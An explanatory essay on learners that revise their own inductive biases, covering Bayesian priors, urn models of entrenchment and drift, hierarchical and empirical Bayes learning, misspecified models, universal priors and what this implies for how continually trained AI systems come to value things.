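# Learners That Revise Their Own Priors, and Whether the Biases They Learn Are Stable

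## What it means for a learner to revise its own prior

People, statistical methods and machine learning systems all learn by generalising from cases they have seen to cases they have not. Past cases alone never determine how to do this, so every learner tends to generalise in some ways and not others. Researchers call this tendency the learner's inductive bias. In the simplest systems, a designer sets the bias before learning starts and it does not change. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) reports that interest in systems that change their bias as they learn grew around 1986. Here, a self-revising learner is one whose experience on past tasks changes how it will generalise on future ones. It may end up with a better bias than any designer would have given it, or with one that nobody chose and that more data will not change.

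### Why every learner needs a bias

In an example from Gordon and desJardins, a learner has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that prefers to describe blocks by size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner that looks only at shape will conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit the data, but they disagree about a small blue sphere. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one conclusion over the other when the data fit both.

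A bias can restrict what a learner is able to express, for example by leaving it no way to represent shape, or it can make the learner favour some descriptions while still being able to express them all. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second kind a soft inductive bias. It matters most for modern neural networks, which are large enough to fit their training data perfectly in many ways. A popular explanation of why they still generalise well is that training favours simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects such simplicity to good generalisation. Neural networks certainly have a bias, but researchers disagree about how to describe it, which makes any change in it harder to track.

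A learner needs some prior to have a reason to expect one rule for guessing to do better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over all eight histories, each rule is right half the time, including rules that predict tomorrow will be the opposite of today.

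Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no rule that works from data alone does well in every possible world, so each rule must have a bias that suits some worlds and not others. They reject the stronger conclusion, drawn by some writers, that all learning algorithms are equally good. That conclusion relies on an average that treats every history as equally probable, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

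A learner that can revise its bias still needs one. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out an argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that for any predictor a computer can run, there is a computable sequence of zeros and ones whose pattern it never learns. The sequence is built by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next digit at each step and choosing a digit to which it gave no more than one half. The argument also applies to a program that revises its own bias, because the program and its revisions together are still a predictor that a computer can run.

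### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics expresses a learner's bias as a prior, the set of probabilities the learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the task's data. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to those data. For each hypothesis, the learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the set of probabilities the learner gives to the hypotheses after seeing the data.

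Suppose a factory makes coins with a red face and a blue face. Some land red 70% of the time and the rest 30%. A learner picks up a coin, gives each kind a prior of 0.5, tosses it once and gets red. Multiplying each prior by that kind's probability of red gives 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a posterior of 0.7 for the red-leaning kind. A second learner starts with a prior of only 0.1 for that kind. Its products are 0.07 and 0.27, so its posterior is about 0.21. After the same toss, the first learner expects red next with probability 0.58 and the second with probability 0.38.

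A prior also determines how a learner will respond to evidence. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, compares two people drawing balls from an urn of ten without putting them back. One knows that the urn holds five red and five white balls. The other believes that a number was picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and that each ball had that chance of being red. Both give the first ball a 50% chance of being red. After seeing the same three reds in a row, they move in opposite directions, with the first person putting the chance of a fourth red at 2/7 and the second putting it at 4/5.

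A learner revises its prior when experience on past tasks changes the probabilities it brings to the next one. Tossing a coin changes a learner's opinion of that coin, but handling many coins can also change what it expects of a new coin before the first toss. If nine of the first ten coins turned out to lean blue, a sensible learner will start on the eleventh with a probability of about 0.1 that it leans red, whatever probability it started with on the first coin.

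One can fairly object that a learner never really revises its prior. Yudkowsky replied to a commenter, "Priors don't update," and added that, from a Bayesian point of view, even an AI that rewrites its own code has a single fixed prior over whole sequences of observations, which already includes all its later changes of mind. Gordon and desJardins likewise grant that a system for shifting bias "is itself just another bias". The objection is formally correct, but it leaves open what probabilities the system will assign on its next task, which anyone predicting the system needs to know. Most real learners also don't have such a prior written down anywhere.

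### The general form of the loop

Write p(t) for the prior that a learner brings to task t, D(t) for the data it meets there, and U for its rule of revision. Then

p(t+1) = U( p(t), D(t) ).

In the simplest case, U is Bayes' rule. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, describes learning as a chain in which each learner's posterior becomes the next learner's prior. Muhlstein expects the bias to grow fairly stable along the chain, because a late learner has inherited most of the broad structure of the world and has only details left to learn. Muhlstein assumes that D(t) comes from the world. But D(t) may also depend on p(t), because a learner chooses where to look, acts on what it believes, and sometimes trains on data that it or an earlier version of it produced. Training on such data creates a closed loop, in which the prior shapes the data used to revise it.

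Three kinds of learner fit the formula.

- A hierarchical Bayesian learner holds a hyperprior, which is a probability distribution over possible priors, and updates it from task to task. In the coin factory it would estimate the mix of coins from those it had already tossed and start on the next coin from that estimate.
- A library-building learner, of which DreamCoder is the best-known example, solves tasks by writing programs and keeps the fragments that prove useful. It treats shorter programs as more probable, so each fragment it keeps raises the prior of every program that the fragment makes shorter.
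- A learned optimizer is an update rule for training models that is itself the product of training on many earlier training runs. Its bias lies in which of the many models that fit the data it tends to arrive at.

### One urn, several sources of data

A learner can be modelled with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. The learner's probability for red on the next draw is the share of red balls in the urn. Each time it sees a colour, it adds a ball of that colour. After three reds, the urn holds four red balls and one blue, so the learner gives red a probability of 4/5, the same answer as the second of Yudkowsky's two people.

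Suppose we start with one red ball and one blue ball, and an outside coin that lands red 70% of the time decides the colour of each ball we add. After n flips, r of them red, the red share is (r + 1)/(n + 2). As n grows, r/n tends to 0.7 and the effect of the two original balls vanishes. Fifty extra blue balls at the start would slow this down but not change the limit. The learned prior, here the red share, therefore converges to the same value whatever its starting point or the order of experience.

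Suppose the update rule stays the same, but the learner now draws its colours from the urn itself, returning each ball along with a new one of the same colour. The first draw is red with probability 1/2. The urn then holds two reds and a blue, so a second red has probability 2/3, and the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues also have probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). This process is Pólya's urn, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the standard result. The red share still settles in every run, but at a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

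This is an example of entrenchment, in which the learned prior settles at a value that depends on the start or on early accidents. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour and the first draw is red, red will end up in the majority with probability 3/4. The thousandth draw moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The starting number of balls also affects how widely the final share varies around one half. Its standard deviation is 0.29 when the urn starts with one ball of each colour and 0.11 when it starts with ten of each.

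The learner could not tell from its own records whether its bias came from its own draws or from an outside source. Pemantle notes that, given the value at which the share settles, the draws behave exactly like independent tosses of a coin with that bias. An urn that reaches 0.4 by reinforcing its own draws therefore leaves the same kind of record as one that is updated on tosses of a 40% coin. *Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) describes how standard methods can similarly settle on stable, confident and systematically wrong beliefs when a learner's own beliefs and actions generate its data and it cannot tell reliable feedback from unreliable.

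A learned prior drifts when it moves away from what outside data support, either by chance or because of built-in biases. Suppose flips of the 70% coin have filled the urn with 700 red balls and 300 blue, and from then on the urn's own draws determine which balls are added. Chance alone will shift the share of red, with a standard deviation of about 0.014. If the coin flips had stopped at seven red and three blue, the standard deviation would be 0.14. To include a built-in bias, suppose instead that each draw adds nine balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. The share of red then tends to one half, regardless of the mix the coin flips had produced. Pemantle points out that the limit is the same even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other, which many people find hard to believe.

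In the nine-to-one urn, the average distance from one half after n draws shrinks in proportion to n raised to the power −0.2, so halving it takes 32 times as many draws. At 1,000 to one, halving it takes roughly 2 to the power 500 times as many, which no learner will ever reach, so a limit can be provable and still have no bearing on what a learner does. The nine-to-one urn also shows that a learner can both converge and drift. It converges because it settles at one half from any start, and in doing so it drifts away from the 0.7 that the outside data supported.

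Let f(x) be the chance that the next ball added is red when the red share is x. In all of these cases, the share can settle only where f(x) = x. For the outside coin, f is always 0.7, so the share can settle only at 0.7. For the urn that feeds on itself, f(x) = x everywhere, so the share can settle at any value. If the learner instead draws three balls and adds one of the majority colour, then f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. A red share of 60% now produces red 64.8% of the time, and the urn ends up all red or all blue. The research agenda *Supervising AIs improving AIs* raises the same worry about language models, that a mild preference could grow with each round when a model shapes its successor's training data.

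A learner can still converge despite feedback, depending largely on how strong the feedback is. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, a lecture on work by the economists Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent, includes a market in which producers' forecast of a price, β, leads to an average price of a + bβ. If b is below 1, forecasts settle at a/(1 − b), provided they stay within bounds. If b is above 1, they move away from that value. In the urn, the slope of f corresponds to b. It is 0 for the outside coin, 1 for the urn that feeds on itself, and 1.5 at the midpoint of the majority rule. If just one draw in ten comes from the 70% coin and the rest come from the urn, the slope falls to 0.9 and the share returns to 0.7 from any start. The return is slow, because halving the average error takes about a thousand times as many draws.

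### Why this bears on what an AI system will value

How an AI system generalises determines what it pursues in situations its training did not cover. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The reward fits "go to red things" as well as "go to crosses", the same ambiguity as in the blocks example. They then gave 108 agents pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training and recorded which one each agent went to. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour. Agents trained on one goal and then another were still drawn to features of the first, even when the second goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the new feature much less, and swapping the order of the stages could change their final preferences.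 These maze agents are very different from commercial AI systems, but nobody could have predicted their final preferences from the second stage alone.

Developers have mostly avoided the issue by stopping the learning at release. The position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues against this because many deployed systems keep receiving usable feedback, such as what people engage with on recommendation systems and which suggestions they accept from coding assistants. This feedback depends on what the system offered, so D(t) depends on p(t). For language models, *Beyond Static Models* (2026) argues that developers must keep aligning a model as policies and norms change, and proposes a training objective with a term that anchors the model to behaviour they have already validated. Including that term is a choice of U, and it would preserve any flaws that earlier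 checks missed along with the behaviour they were right to approve.

A test at release measures how a system generalises at that point. If the system keeps learning, its later values will depend on how it interprets new data, and that data will in turn change how it interprets what comes next. Forecasting those values therefore requires knowing the system's current bias, the rule by which it revises that bias, and the source of its data. Researchers disagree about what the forecast would be.

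Some researchers expect learners to converge on the truth, because data from enough tasks will correct a poor prior. Others expect the starting point to have a lasting effect, because a learner revises its prior under a hyperprior, which also has to come from somewhere. A third group expects entrenchment, in which the concepts a learner forms early make some later solutions easier to find, so those concepts stay in use. A fourth group expects learners to drift towards their built-in biases, especially when they train on their own output and have little outside data to correct them.

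## The case for convergence: hierarchical Bayesian learners

Researchers who expect convergence treat a prior as one more thing to learn from data, so a learner that meets enough tasks should end up with a good prior wherever it started. Their standard example is the hierarchical Bayesian learner. Several theorems support this view, but only under conditions that are often violated in practice. When one is violated, the learner can look as settled as if it had found the truth.

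### A self-revising learner as one fixed prior

Yudkowsky's claim that priors never update rests on a construction in *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Take a program that reads a record of red and white balls drawn from an urn and returns the probability that the next ball is red. One such program adds one to the number of reds and divides by the number of draws plus two. To find the probability it gives to the sequence red, white, white, red, red, we multiply the probabilities it gives each ball in turn: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/60. Repeating this for every sequence of ten balls gives a table of 1,024 probabilities. The table contains every prediction the program could make about ten draws, so it stays the same even as the program learns and its predictions change. The same conversion works for a program that rewrites its own rules partway through, as long as it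 always returns a probability for the next observation.

A hyperprior can be included in the table too. Yudkowsky imagines someone who assigns probability one third to each of three processes that may have filled the urn. This person can average the three tables into one and use it to learn from the draws which process was at work. A hierarchical learner averages many more tables, weighted by its hyperprior.

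A learner can't learn from coin tosses if its prior makes all sequences equally probable. In Yudkowsky's example in *Inductive prior*, such a learner still gives heads a probability of one half after thirty heads in a row. With a good prior, Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on *Inductive Bias*, "nearly all of the information will come from the environment". But he also granted, in the comments on *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, that agents who disagree about likelihoods "may trivially fail to converge". The fixed-prior view makes the question of convergence precise, but we need particular models to answer it.

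### What earlier bags of marbles teach about the next one

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, start with an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A stack holds many bags of marbles. You empty several bags and find that some held only black marbles and others only white. You then draw one black marble from a new bag. A single marble is normally weak evidence about a whole bag, but here you would bet that the rest are black too, because you have learned that bags in this stack are uniform in colour. Kemp and colleagues call this an overhypothesis, meaning abstract knowledge that determines which hypotheses a learner considers in each case.

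In their model, the learner's prior for the share of black marbles in a bag is a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over proportions. In the symmetric case it has one parameter, the total weight a. The learner predicts as though it had already drawn a/2 black marbles and a/2 white ones from the bag. After one black draw, it therefore gives the next marble a probability of being black of

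(1 + a/2) / (1 + a).

This is 95% if a is 0.1 and 55% if a is 10. A small a expresses the belief that each bag is nearly uniform, and a large a expresses the belief that each bag is close to an even mixture.

The learner can use earlier bags to infer which value of a to use. Suppose it considers only 0.1 and 10, starts with even odds, and draws two marbles from each bag. The first marble is black half the time whatever a is, so its colour gives no evidence about a. The second marble matches the first with probability 0.955 if a is 0.1 and 0.545 if a is 10, so each matching pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by 1.75. A mixed pair has probability 0.045 if a is 0.1 and 0.455 if a is 10, so it divides those odds by ten. Before seeing any bags, the learner would give the second marble a 75% chance of being black if the first was black. After five matching pairs, the odds for 0.1 are about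 16 to 1, and that chance is 93% for a new bag. One mixed pair from a sixth bag lowers it to 80%.

Kemp and colleagues allow a to take any positive value and let the learner learn whether the stack as a whole favours one colour. If their learner has seen ten all-black bags and ten all-white ones, and then sees one black marble from a new bag, it expects 99% of that bag to be black. A learner whose a is fixed at its average value under the hyperprior expects only 75%, however many bags it has seen.

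A learner can also acquire abstract knowledge before concrete knowledge, because every bag provides evidence about bags in general, while only a few draws provide direct evidence about any one bag. In one simulation, the learner saw two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. It became fairly sure how mixed the bags tended to be but remained unsure about each one. Kemp and colleagues also varied how they divided 64 draws among uniform bags. The learner learned the most about uniformity from two draws from each of 32 bags, and nothing about it from one draw from each of 64 bags.

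There is some evidence that children learn this way. Kemp and colleagues discuss a 2002 experiment in which Smith and others taught 17-month-olds the names of four made-up kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed the children an object of a new kind and asked them to pick another from three candidates. The children picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time, a preference that children don't normally show even at 19 months. The model reproduces this preference. However, children who had the same training without hearing names did not extend the preference to new kinds, although the model predicts that they should have if they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that these children may not have understood this, which would make the result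 consistent with the model, but this explanation still needs testing.

### How many tasks a learner needs

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, Baxter (2011) proves a general result about learning a bias from many tasks. Baxter assumes that tasks are drawn from a fixed probability distribution, called an environment. The learner sees m examples from each of n tasks and picks a bias, which is a restricted set of hypotheses that contains a good solution to each task. If n and m are both large enough, the chosen set will with high probability contain solutions to new tasks from the same environment that are nearly as good on average. The paper also cites an experiment in which Baxter and Bartlett trained a similarity measure on 400 Japanese characters and then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

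Learning tasks together can greatly reduce the number of examples each one needs. Suppose all tasks share features described by W numbers, and each task needs only k more numbers of its own. Baxter shows that when n tasks are learned together, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to k + W/n. If k is 10 and W is 10,000, this expression equals 10,010 for one task and 20 for a thousand tasks. It can never fall below 10, because the learner must still learn each task's own k numbers.

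Baxter (2020), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter that dates from the 1990s, gives the Bayesian version. It measures loss as the extra information a learner needs to encode its data because it does not know the true distribution. As m grows, the total loss per task is approximately

(log m / 2) × (k + W/n),

and a learner that knew the true prior from the start would lose (log m / 2) × k. The difference, which is the cost of having to learn the prior, shrinks to nothing as the number of tasks grows. This is the convergence view in its purest form.

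Baxter notes that the theorem requires the hyperprior to give the true prior a positive density. If the environment has no small set of useful features, a learner built to look for one will still find features, but they will work badly. The guarantee also covers only the average error across tasks. A learner with an average error of 2% could have an error of 10% on up to one task in five.

### What a wrong prior costs in the meantime

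A learner has to act before its prior has converged. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound what this can cost. They study Thompson sampling, a method in which the learner picks one possible world at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best in that world, observes the reward and repeats. Let H be the number of steps in a task, and let B be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two actions. Let ε be the distance between the learner's prior and the true one, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Using the wrong prior then costs at most

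2 × H² × ε × B

in expected reward over the task. H appears twice because a longer task gives the learner more chances to act differently from how it would have acted with the true prior, and more reward to lose once it has.

In a task of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the wrong prior reduces the total reward by at most 0.2 out of a possible 10 if ε is 0.001. If ε is 0.05, the bound is 10 and guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss grows with the square of H, so no general bound could be much better. In very long tasks the learner has time to recover, and its prior needs only a "grain of truth", their term for a tiny probability on the true state of the world. Their example of a short task is a news site that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

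Their experiments show that revising only part of a prior can limit how much a learner improves. In one, each task offered six actions over ten steps, and actions in the same group of three had correlated rewards. A learner that estimated the average rewards from earlier tasks but assumed no correlations improved quickly and then levelled off. A learner that also estimated the correlations took longer, but after about 5,000 exploratory tasks it performed nearly as well as one that had the true prior from the start.

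### When the learned prior must converge

To converge on the truth, a hierarchical learner must give the true prior some weight at the start, but a very small weight will do. Suppose the true value of a is 0.1, and the learner starts with odds of a million to one in favour of 10. The pair of marbles from each bag typically multiplies the odds for 0.1 by about 1.54, so about 32 bags make the odds even. If the starting weight had been zero, no number of bags would have raised it. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo, 2012) discusses a related 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. If two learners agree on which events have probability zero, their predictions will come to agree as they see more of the same data.

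The data must also come from outside the learner, unlike the urn's draws, which were fed back into it, and the source must keep producing the same mix of tasks. The learner can still choose its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues use the fact that a posterior depends on the actions taken and the resulting observations, not on how the learner chose those actions. But the learner learns nothing about an action it never takes, so in their method it spends its early tasks exploring, whatever actions its current prior favors. It also needs at least two observations per task, for the same reason that Kemp's learner could learn nothing about uniformity from single marbles.

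The last condition is that the learner keeps its full posterior, including the priors that now look unlikely. This can take a lot of computation, so many practitioners skip it.

### Fitting one prior and discarding the rest

The usual shortcut is empirical Bayes. The learner picks the prior in a family that gives the observed data the highest probability (the marginal likelihood) and treats it as known, instead of averaging over all the priors in the family. *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning* (Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone, 2026) shows that this often works well. As data accumulate, the fitted prior approaches whichever member of the family gives the true parameter value the highest density, and the learner's posterior approaches the one that prior would have produced.

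The agreement between empirical Bayes posteriors and posteriors from smooth priors fails when the family of priors can put unlimited density on the true value. Suppose the family consists of bell curves centred on zero and the true value is zero. A narrower curve always gives zero a higher density, so no width above zero is best. Petrone and colleagues show that in such cases the empirical Bayes posterior is too concentrated around the true value to agree with the posterior from any smooth prior. They also describe a case, found by Scott and Berger in 2010, that arises when choosing which variables belong in a regression. The fitted probability that any given variable belongs can be exactly 0 or exactly 1, in which case the prior rules out every model except the one with no variables or the one with all of them, respectively.

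Petrone and colleagues conjectured what the fitted prior converges to in these cases, and Rizzelli and colleagues proved it. In the bell-curve example, the fitted width converges to zero, so the prior collapses onto a point. They also cover mixed cases, in which the prior collapses for some quantities and stays spread out for others. Putting a hyperprior on the width, as a full Bayesian would, typically prevents this collapse.

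In both papers, the learner estimates a single fixed quantity whose true value lies at the point of collapse, so the learner is overconfident but roughly right. A learner that carries its fitted prior to new tasks is at greater risk of error, because the next task's true value may be different.

### Eight towns and a ninth

Suppose a learner estimates the average delivery time in one town after another, using a sample of deliveries from each. The sampling error in each average has a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so its variance is 36. The first eight sample averages are 41, 44, 47, 49, 51, 53, 56 and 59 minutes. The learner uses a bell curve as its prior for a town's true average, and fits the curve's mean and variance to these figures. Their mean is 50 and their variance is about 32. Because this is less than the sampling variance of 36, the best-fitting variance between towns is zero.

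These figures are not unusual. Even if the towns' true averages had a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the fitted variance for a set of eight would still be zero about 40% of the time.

In the ninth town, the sample average is 80 minutes. Under Bayes' rule, the learner's estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample average. If the prior has variance v, the sample average gets a weight of v/(v + 36), where 36 is its sampling variance. When v is zero, the weight is zero, so the learner ignores the sample and estimates 50 minutes, the prior mean. A sample a hundred times larger would reduce the 36 to 0.36, but the weight would still be zero.

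A full Bayesian learner could have done much better with the same nine figures. Suppose it takes the mean to be 50 minutes and starts by giving equal probability to four possible standard deviations between towns: 0, 5, 10 and 20 minutes. After eight towns, it too finds zero the most probable, at 63%. The ninth town cuts that probability to 0.2%, and the learner estimates 71 minutes for that town.

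The empirical Bayes learner can recover if it has kept the raw figures. Refitting the prior to all nine figures gives a standard deviation of 9 minutes and an estimate of 72 for the ninth town. If the learner has kept only its own estimates, its records contain 50 minutes for all nine towns, so the fitted variance is zero again and will remain zero however many towns follow and however much they differ.

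Keeping only estimates can also ruin a prior that starts out correct. Suppose the true variance between towns is 100 and the learner starts with v = 100. After estimating each large batch of new towns, it resets v to the variance of those estimates. Each estimate lies closer to the mean than the sample it came from, and the estimates vary less than the towns do. The fitted variance falls to 74, 61 and 54 over the first three batches and is below 1 after 23, even though every batch brings new outside data. The learner can prevent this by also recording each estimate's uncertainty as a variance and adding the average of those variances to the variance of the estimates, which keeps the fitted variance at 100. This correction cannot restore a prior that has already collapsed, because a learner with v at zero records no uncertainty.

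### Settling on the least bad hypothesis

Keeping the full posterior does not help if every prior the learner considers is wrong. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior then narrows to a limited set of hypotheses, but may keep shifting among them if there is more than one. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for a broad class of models that the posterior concentrates around the hypotheses closest to the truth. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an observation's true probability and its probability under the hypothesis. This divergence is large when common events have very low probability under the hypothesis.

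Suppose the learner in the marble example considers only 0.1 and 10 as values of a, and the true value is 1. Pairs of marbles then match 75% of the time. The value 0.1 predicts 95.5% and the value 10 predicts 54.5%, so both are wrong by the same amount. But there are about three matching pairs for every mixed one. The three matching pairs together multiply the odds for 0.1 by 5.4, while the mixed pair divides them by ten, so the odds shift toward 10. After a thousand bags, the learner will almost certainly have settled on 10, and it will predict a 55% chance that the second marble matches the first, when the correct figure is 75%. It converges on 10 from any starting odds that rule out neither value, even though the true value is 1.

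If pairs instead matched about 80.4% of the time, these effects would cancel and the odds would drift without settling on either value. However much data it saw, the learner would keep spending long periods nearly certain of one value before becoming nearly certain of the other.

A larger set of hypotheses can prevent some errors. Objects of one category tend to share a shape, while samples of one substance tend to share a material and can have any shape, so a single overhypothesis about shape will be wrong for one or the other. Kemp and colleagues built a second learner that could sort categories into kinds, each with its own overhypothesis, without the number of kinds being specified in advance. Given two examples from each of four categories, it correctly sorted the categories into objects and substances, then generalised by shape for solids and by material for non-solids. This worked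 because its designers had given some prior probability to every possible way of sorting the categories. A learner without that option would have settled on a compromise between objects and substances, and more categories would only have made it more confident in that compromise.

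## The case for lasting dependence on the start: priors over priors

A hierarchical learner can correct a poor prior because it has a hyperprior. To correct a poor hyperprior, it would need a probability distribution over hyperpriors, and to correct that, a further distribution. However many levels a designer adds, the learner cannot revise the top one. Some researchers therefore expect a self-revising learner to stay dependent on its starting point. With a good hyperprior and enough tasks, that dependence can become too small to matter, but higher levels get less data. In the marble example, the learner finds out about a bag from draws, about a stack from bags, and about stacks in general only from many stacks. A learner that has seen one stack has in effect one observation at that top level, so its beliefs there stay close to what the designer chose.

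One way to avoid adding levels forever would be to use a stationary distribution, which stays the same when the process is applied again and so needs no level above it. Markus Müller looked for one over computers, and Abram Demski later proposed one over systems that judge each other's values.

### Algorithmic probability

A candidate for the top level is a prior so broad that it covers every pattern a computer can produce. Suppose we feed a computer U a stream of coin tosses as its program and ask how likely it is to stop with the string s as its output. A particular program of n binary digits comes up with probability 2^−n, so the answer is

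P(s) = the sum of 2^−|x| over all programs x that make U output s,

where |x| is the length of x. This is the algorithmic probability of s. It favours strings that have short programs, which makes it a precise form of the preference for simple explanations. U has to be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other computer once it has read the right digits.

The probability a string gets can depend heavily on which universal computer we choose. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an example in which s is the result of a million fair coin tosses. An ordinary computer almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. But we can build another computer that outputs s when its input is 0, and runs the rest of its input on the ordinary computer when the first digit is 1. This computer is also universal, but it gives s a probability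 of more than one half.

Such disagreements have a limit. If one computer can imitate another after reading c extra digits, its probability for any string is at least 2^−c times the other's. The odd computer needs one digit to imitate the ordinary one, so choosing the odd computer at worst halves the probability of everything else. The ordinary computer needs about a million digits to imitate the odd one. If two learners used these priors to guess the digits of s one at a time, the learner with the odd computer would get them all right and the other would get about half a million wrong. Müller grants that a fixed constant matters little for long enough strings, but points out that the strings in AI and physics are often short.

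### A random walk among computers

The odd computer looks unnatural, and Müller tries to make that judgement precise. It is harder for other computers to imitate than the ordinary computer is. Müller therefore imagines a random walk that starts at any universal computer. The computer reads one random bit and then treats the rest of its input exactly as some other computer would, so the walk moves to that other computer. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal computer, the walk takes that one. If the share of time spent at each computer settled down in the long run, it would give each computer a probability that did not depend on where the walk began.

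This would work if the ordinary and odd computers were the only two. The walk would leave the odd computer at once and return with a chance of about 2^−1,000,000 per step, so the odd computer's share would be about 2^−1,000,000. Weighting each computer's answer by its share would give s a probability of about 1.5 × 2^−1,000,000, close to the ordinary computer's answer.

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists once the walk can visit every universal computer. The proof constructs an endless chain of computers, M1, M2, M3 and so on. M1 reads its input in blocks of one digit, then two, then three. If a block is all zeros, M1 runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal computer. If not, it goes on to the next block and from then on behaves as the next computer in the chain. A block of i random digits is all zeros with probability 2^−i, so the chance that the walk stays on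 the chain for ever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M1 therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning. Because every universal computer can imitate every other, the walk visits each one only finitely many times. Its long-run share of time at each computer is zero, so the shares cannot add up to one. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each computer in it mostly produces a slightly altered copy of itself.

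A stationary distribution does exist for some smaller sets of computers. Müller picks a string, say 101, and modifies every computer so that it restarts as one fixed reference computer whenever 101 appears in the input. From any computer in this set, the next three digits are 101 with a chance of at least 1/8, so the walk keeps returning to the reference computer, whose share is at least 1/8. The restart works like the occasional outside coin toss that pulled the urn back to 70% red. But the resulting probabilities depend on which string and reference computer the designer chose.

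### The renaming argument

Müller argues that there is no one natural set of computers that everyone should use. Any computable rule that renames strings one for one can be applied to the outputs of every computer in a set. The renamed computers imitate each other through exactly the same inputs as before, so each keeps the same share of the walk among them. If the original set gave s a probability of 1/100, the new set gives 1/100 to whatever string s became. Both sets have a stationary distribution, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either.

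Müller's example is a box of gas whose state someone records as a string. One person might list the particles' positions before their velocities and another might do the reverse, so they could assign different complexities to the same state. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a computer must fail. The theorems cover only the random walk. The wider conclusion rests on an informal argument, which is persuasive because any method that gives probabilities to strings leaves open what the strings stand for. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also see no answer in sight to the question of which machine to use.

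### Where more data do not help

The choice of computer matters least to a learner that only predicts. Leike and Hutter explain that changing the computer changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence by at most a constant. No such result is known for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI sticks to a given policy because it expects any departure to bring zero reward for ever.

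Suppose the policy earns 0.5 per step, the maximum is 1, and the prior gives a 90% chance of endless zeros after any departure. The expected reward from departing is then at most 0.1 per step. The agent therefore keeps to the policy, gets no evidence for or against its belief, and still holds it at 90% after a million steps. Leike and Hutter write that the bias of AIXI's prior "is retained indefinitely". They add that extra exploration can reduce the problem, but the designer would have to build it in.

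No computer can calculate algorithmic probability exactly, so real learners can only approximate it. By Putnam's argument, any computable approximation will fail to learn some computable sequence, and two approximations may fail on different ones. They can then disagree about which events have probability zero, and if they do, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees that their predictions will come to agree.

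There are also questions that no data can settle. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything a learner will ever observe, the ratio of their posteriors always equals the ratio of their priors. If one has a program 20 bits shorter, it starts out favoured by about a million to one and stays that way. Questions about how an AI system should behave may be of this kind, because people cannot check all the answers.

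### Learning at all levels

*Learning Normativity* (Demski, 2020) tries to handle such questions. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense people have in mind when they say "should". The main example is language. Children learn correct usage from speakers who make mistakes, and nobody can state all the rules the children end up following. Demski infers that an AI system will never have perfect feedback, because any label, rule or demonstration may be wrong, and will never have a perfect loss function, the score that training tries to reduce.

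Designers who cannot write down human values can have the system learn them, but they must then specify how it should learn. If they have it learn that as well, they need a specification one level higher, which leads to a regress. Demski thinks each step gains something, and asks how a system could learn at every level at once.

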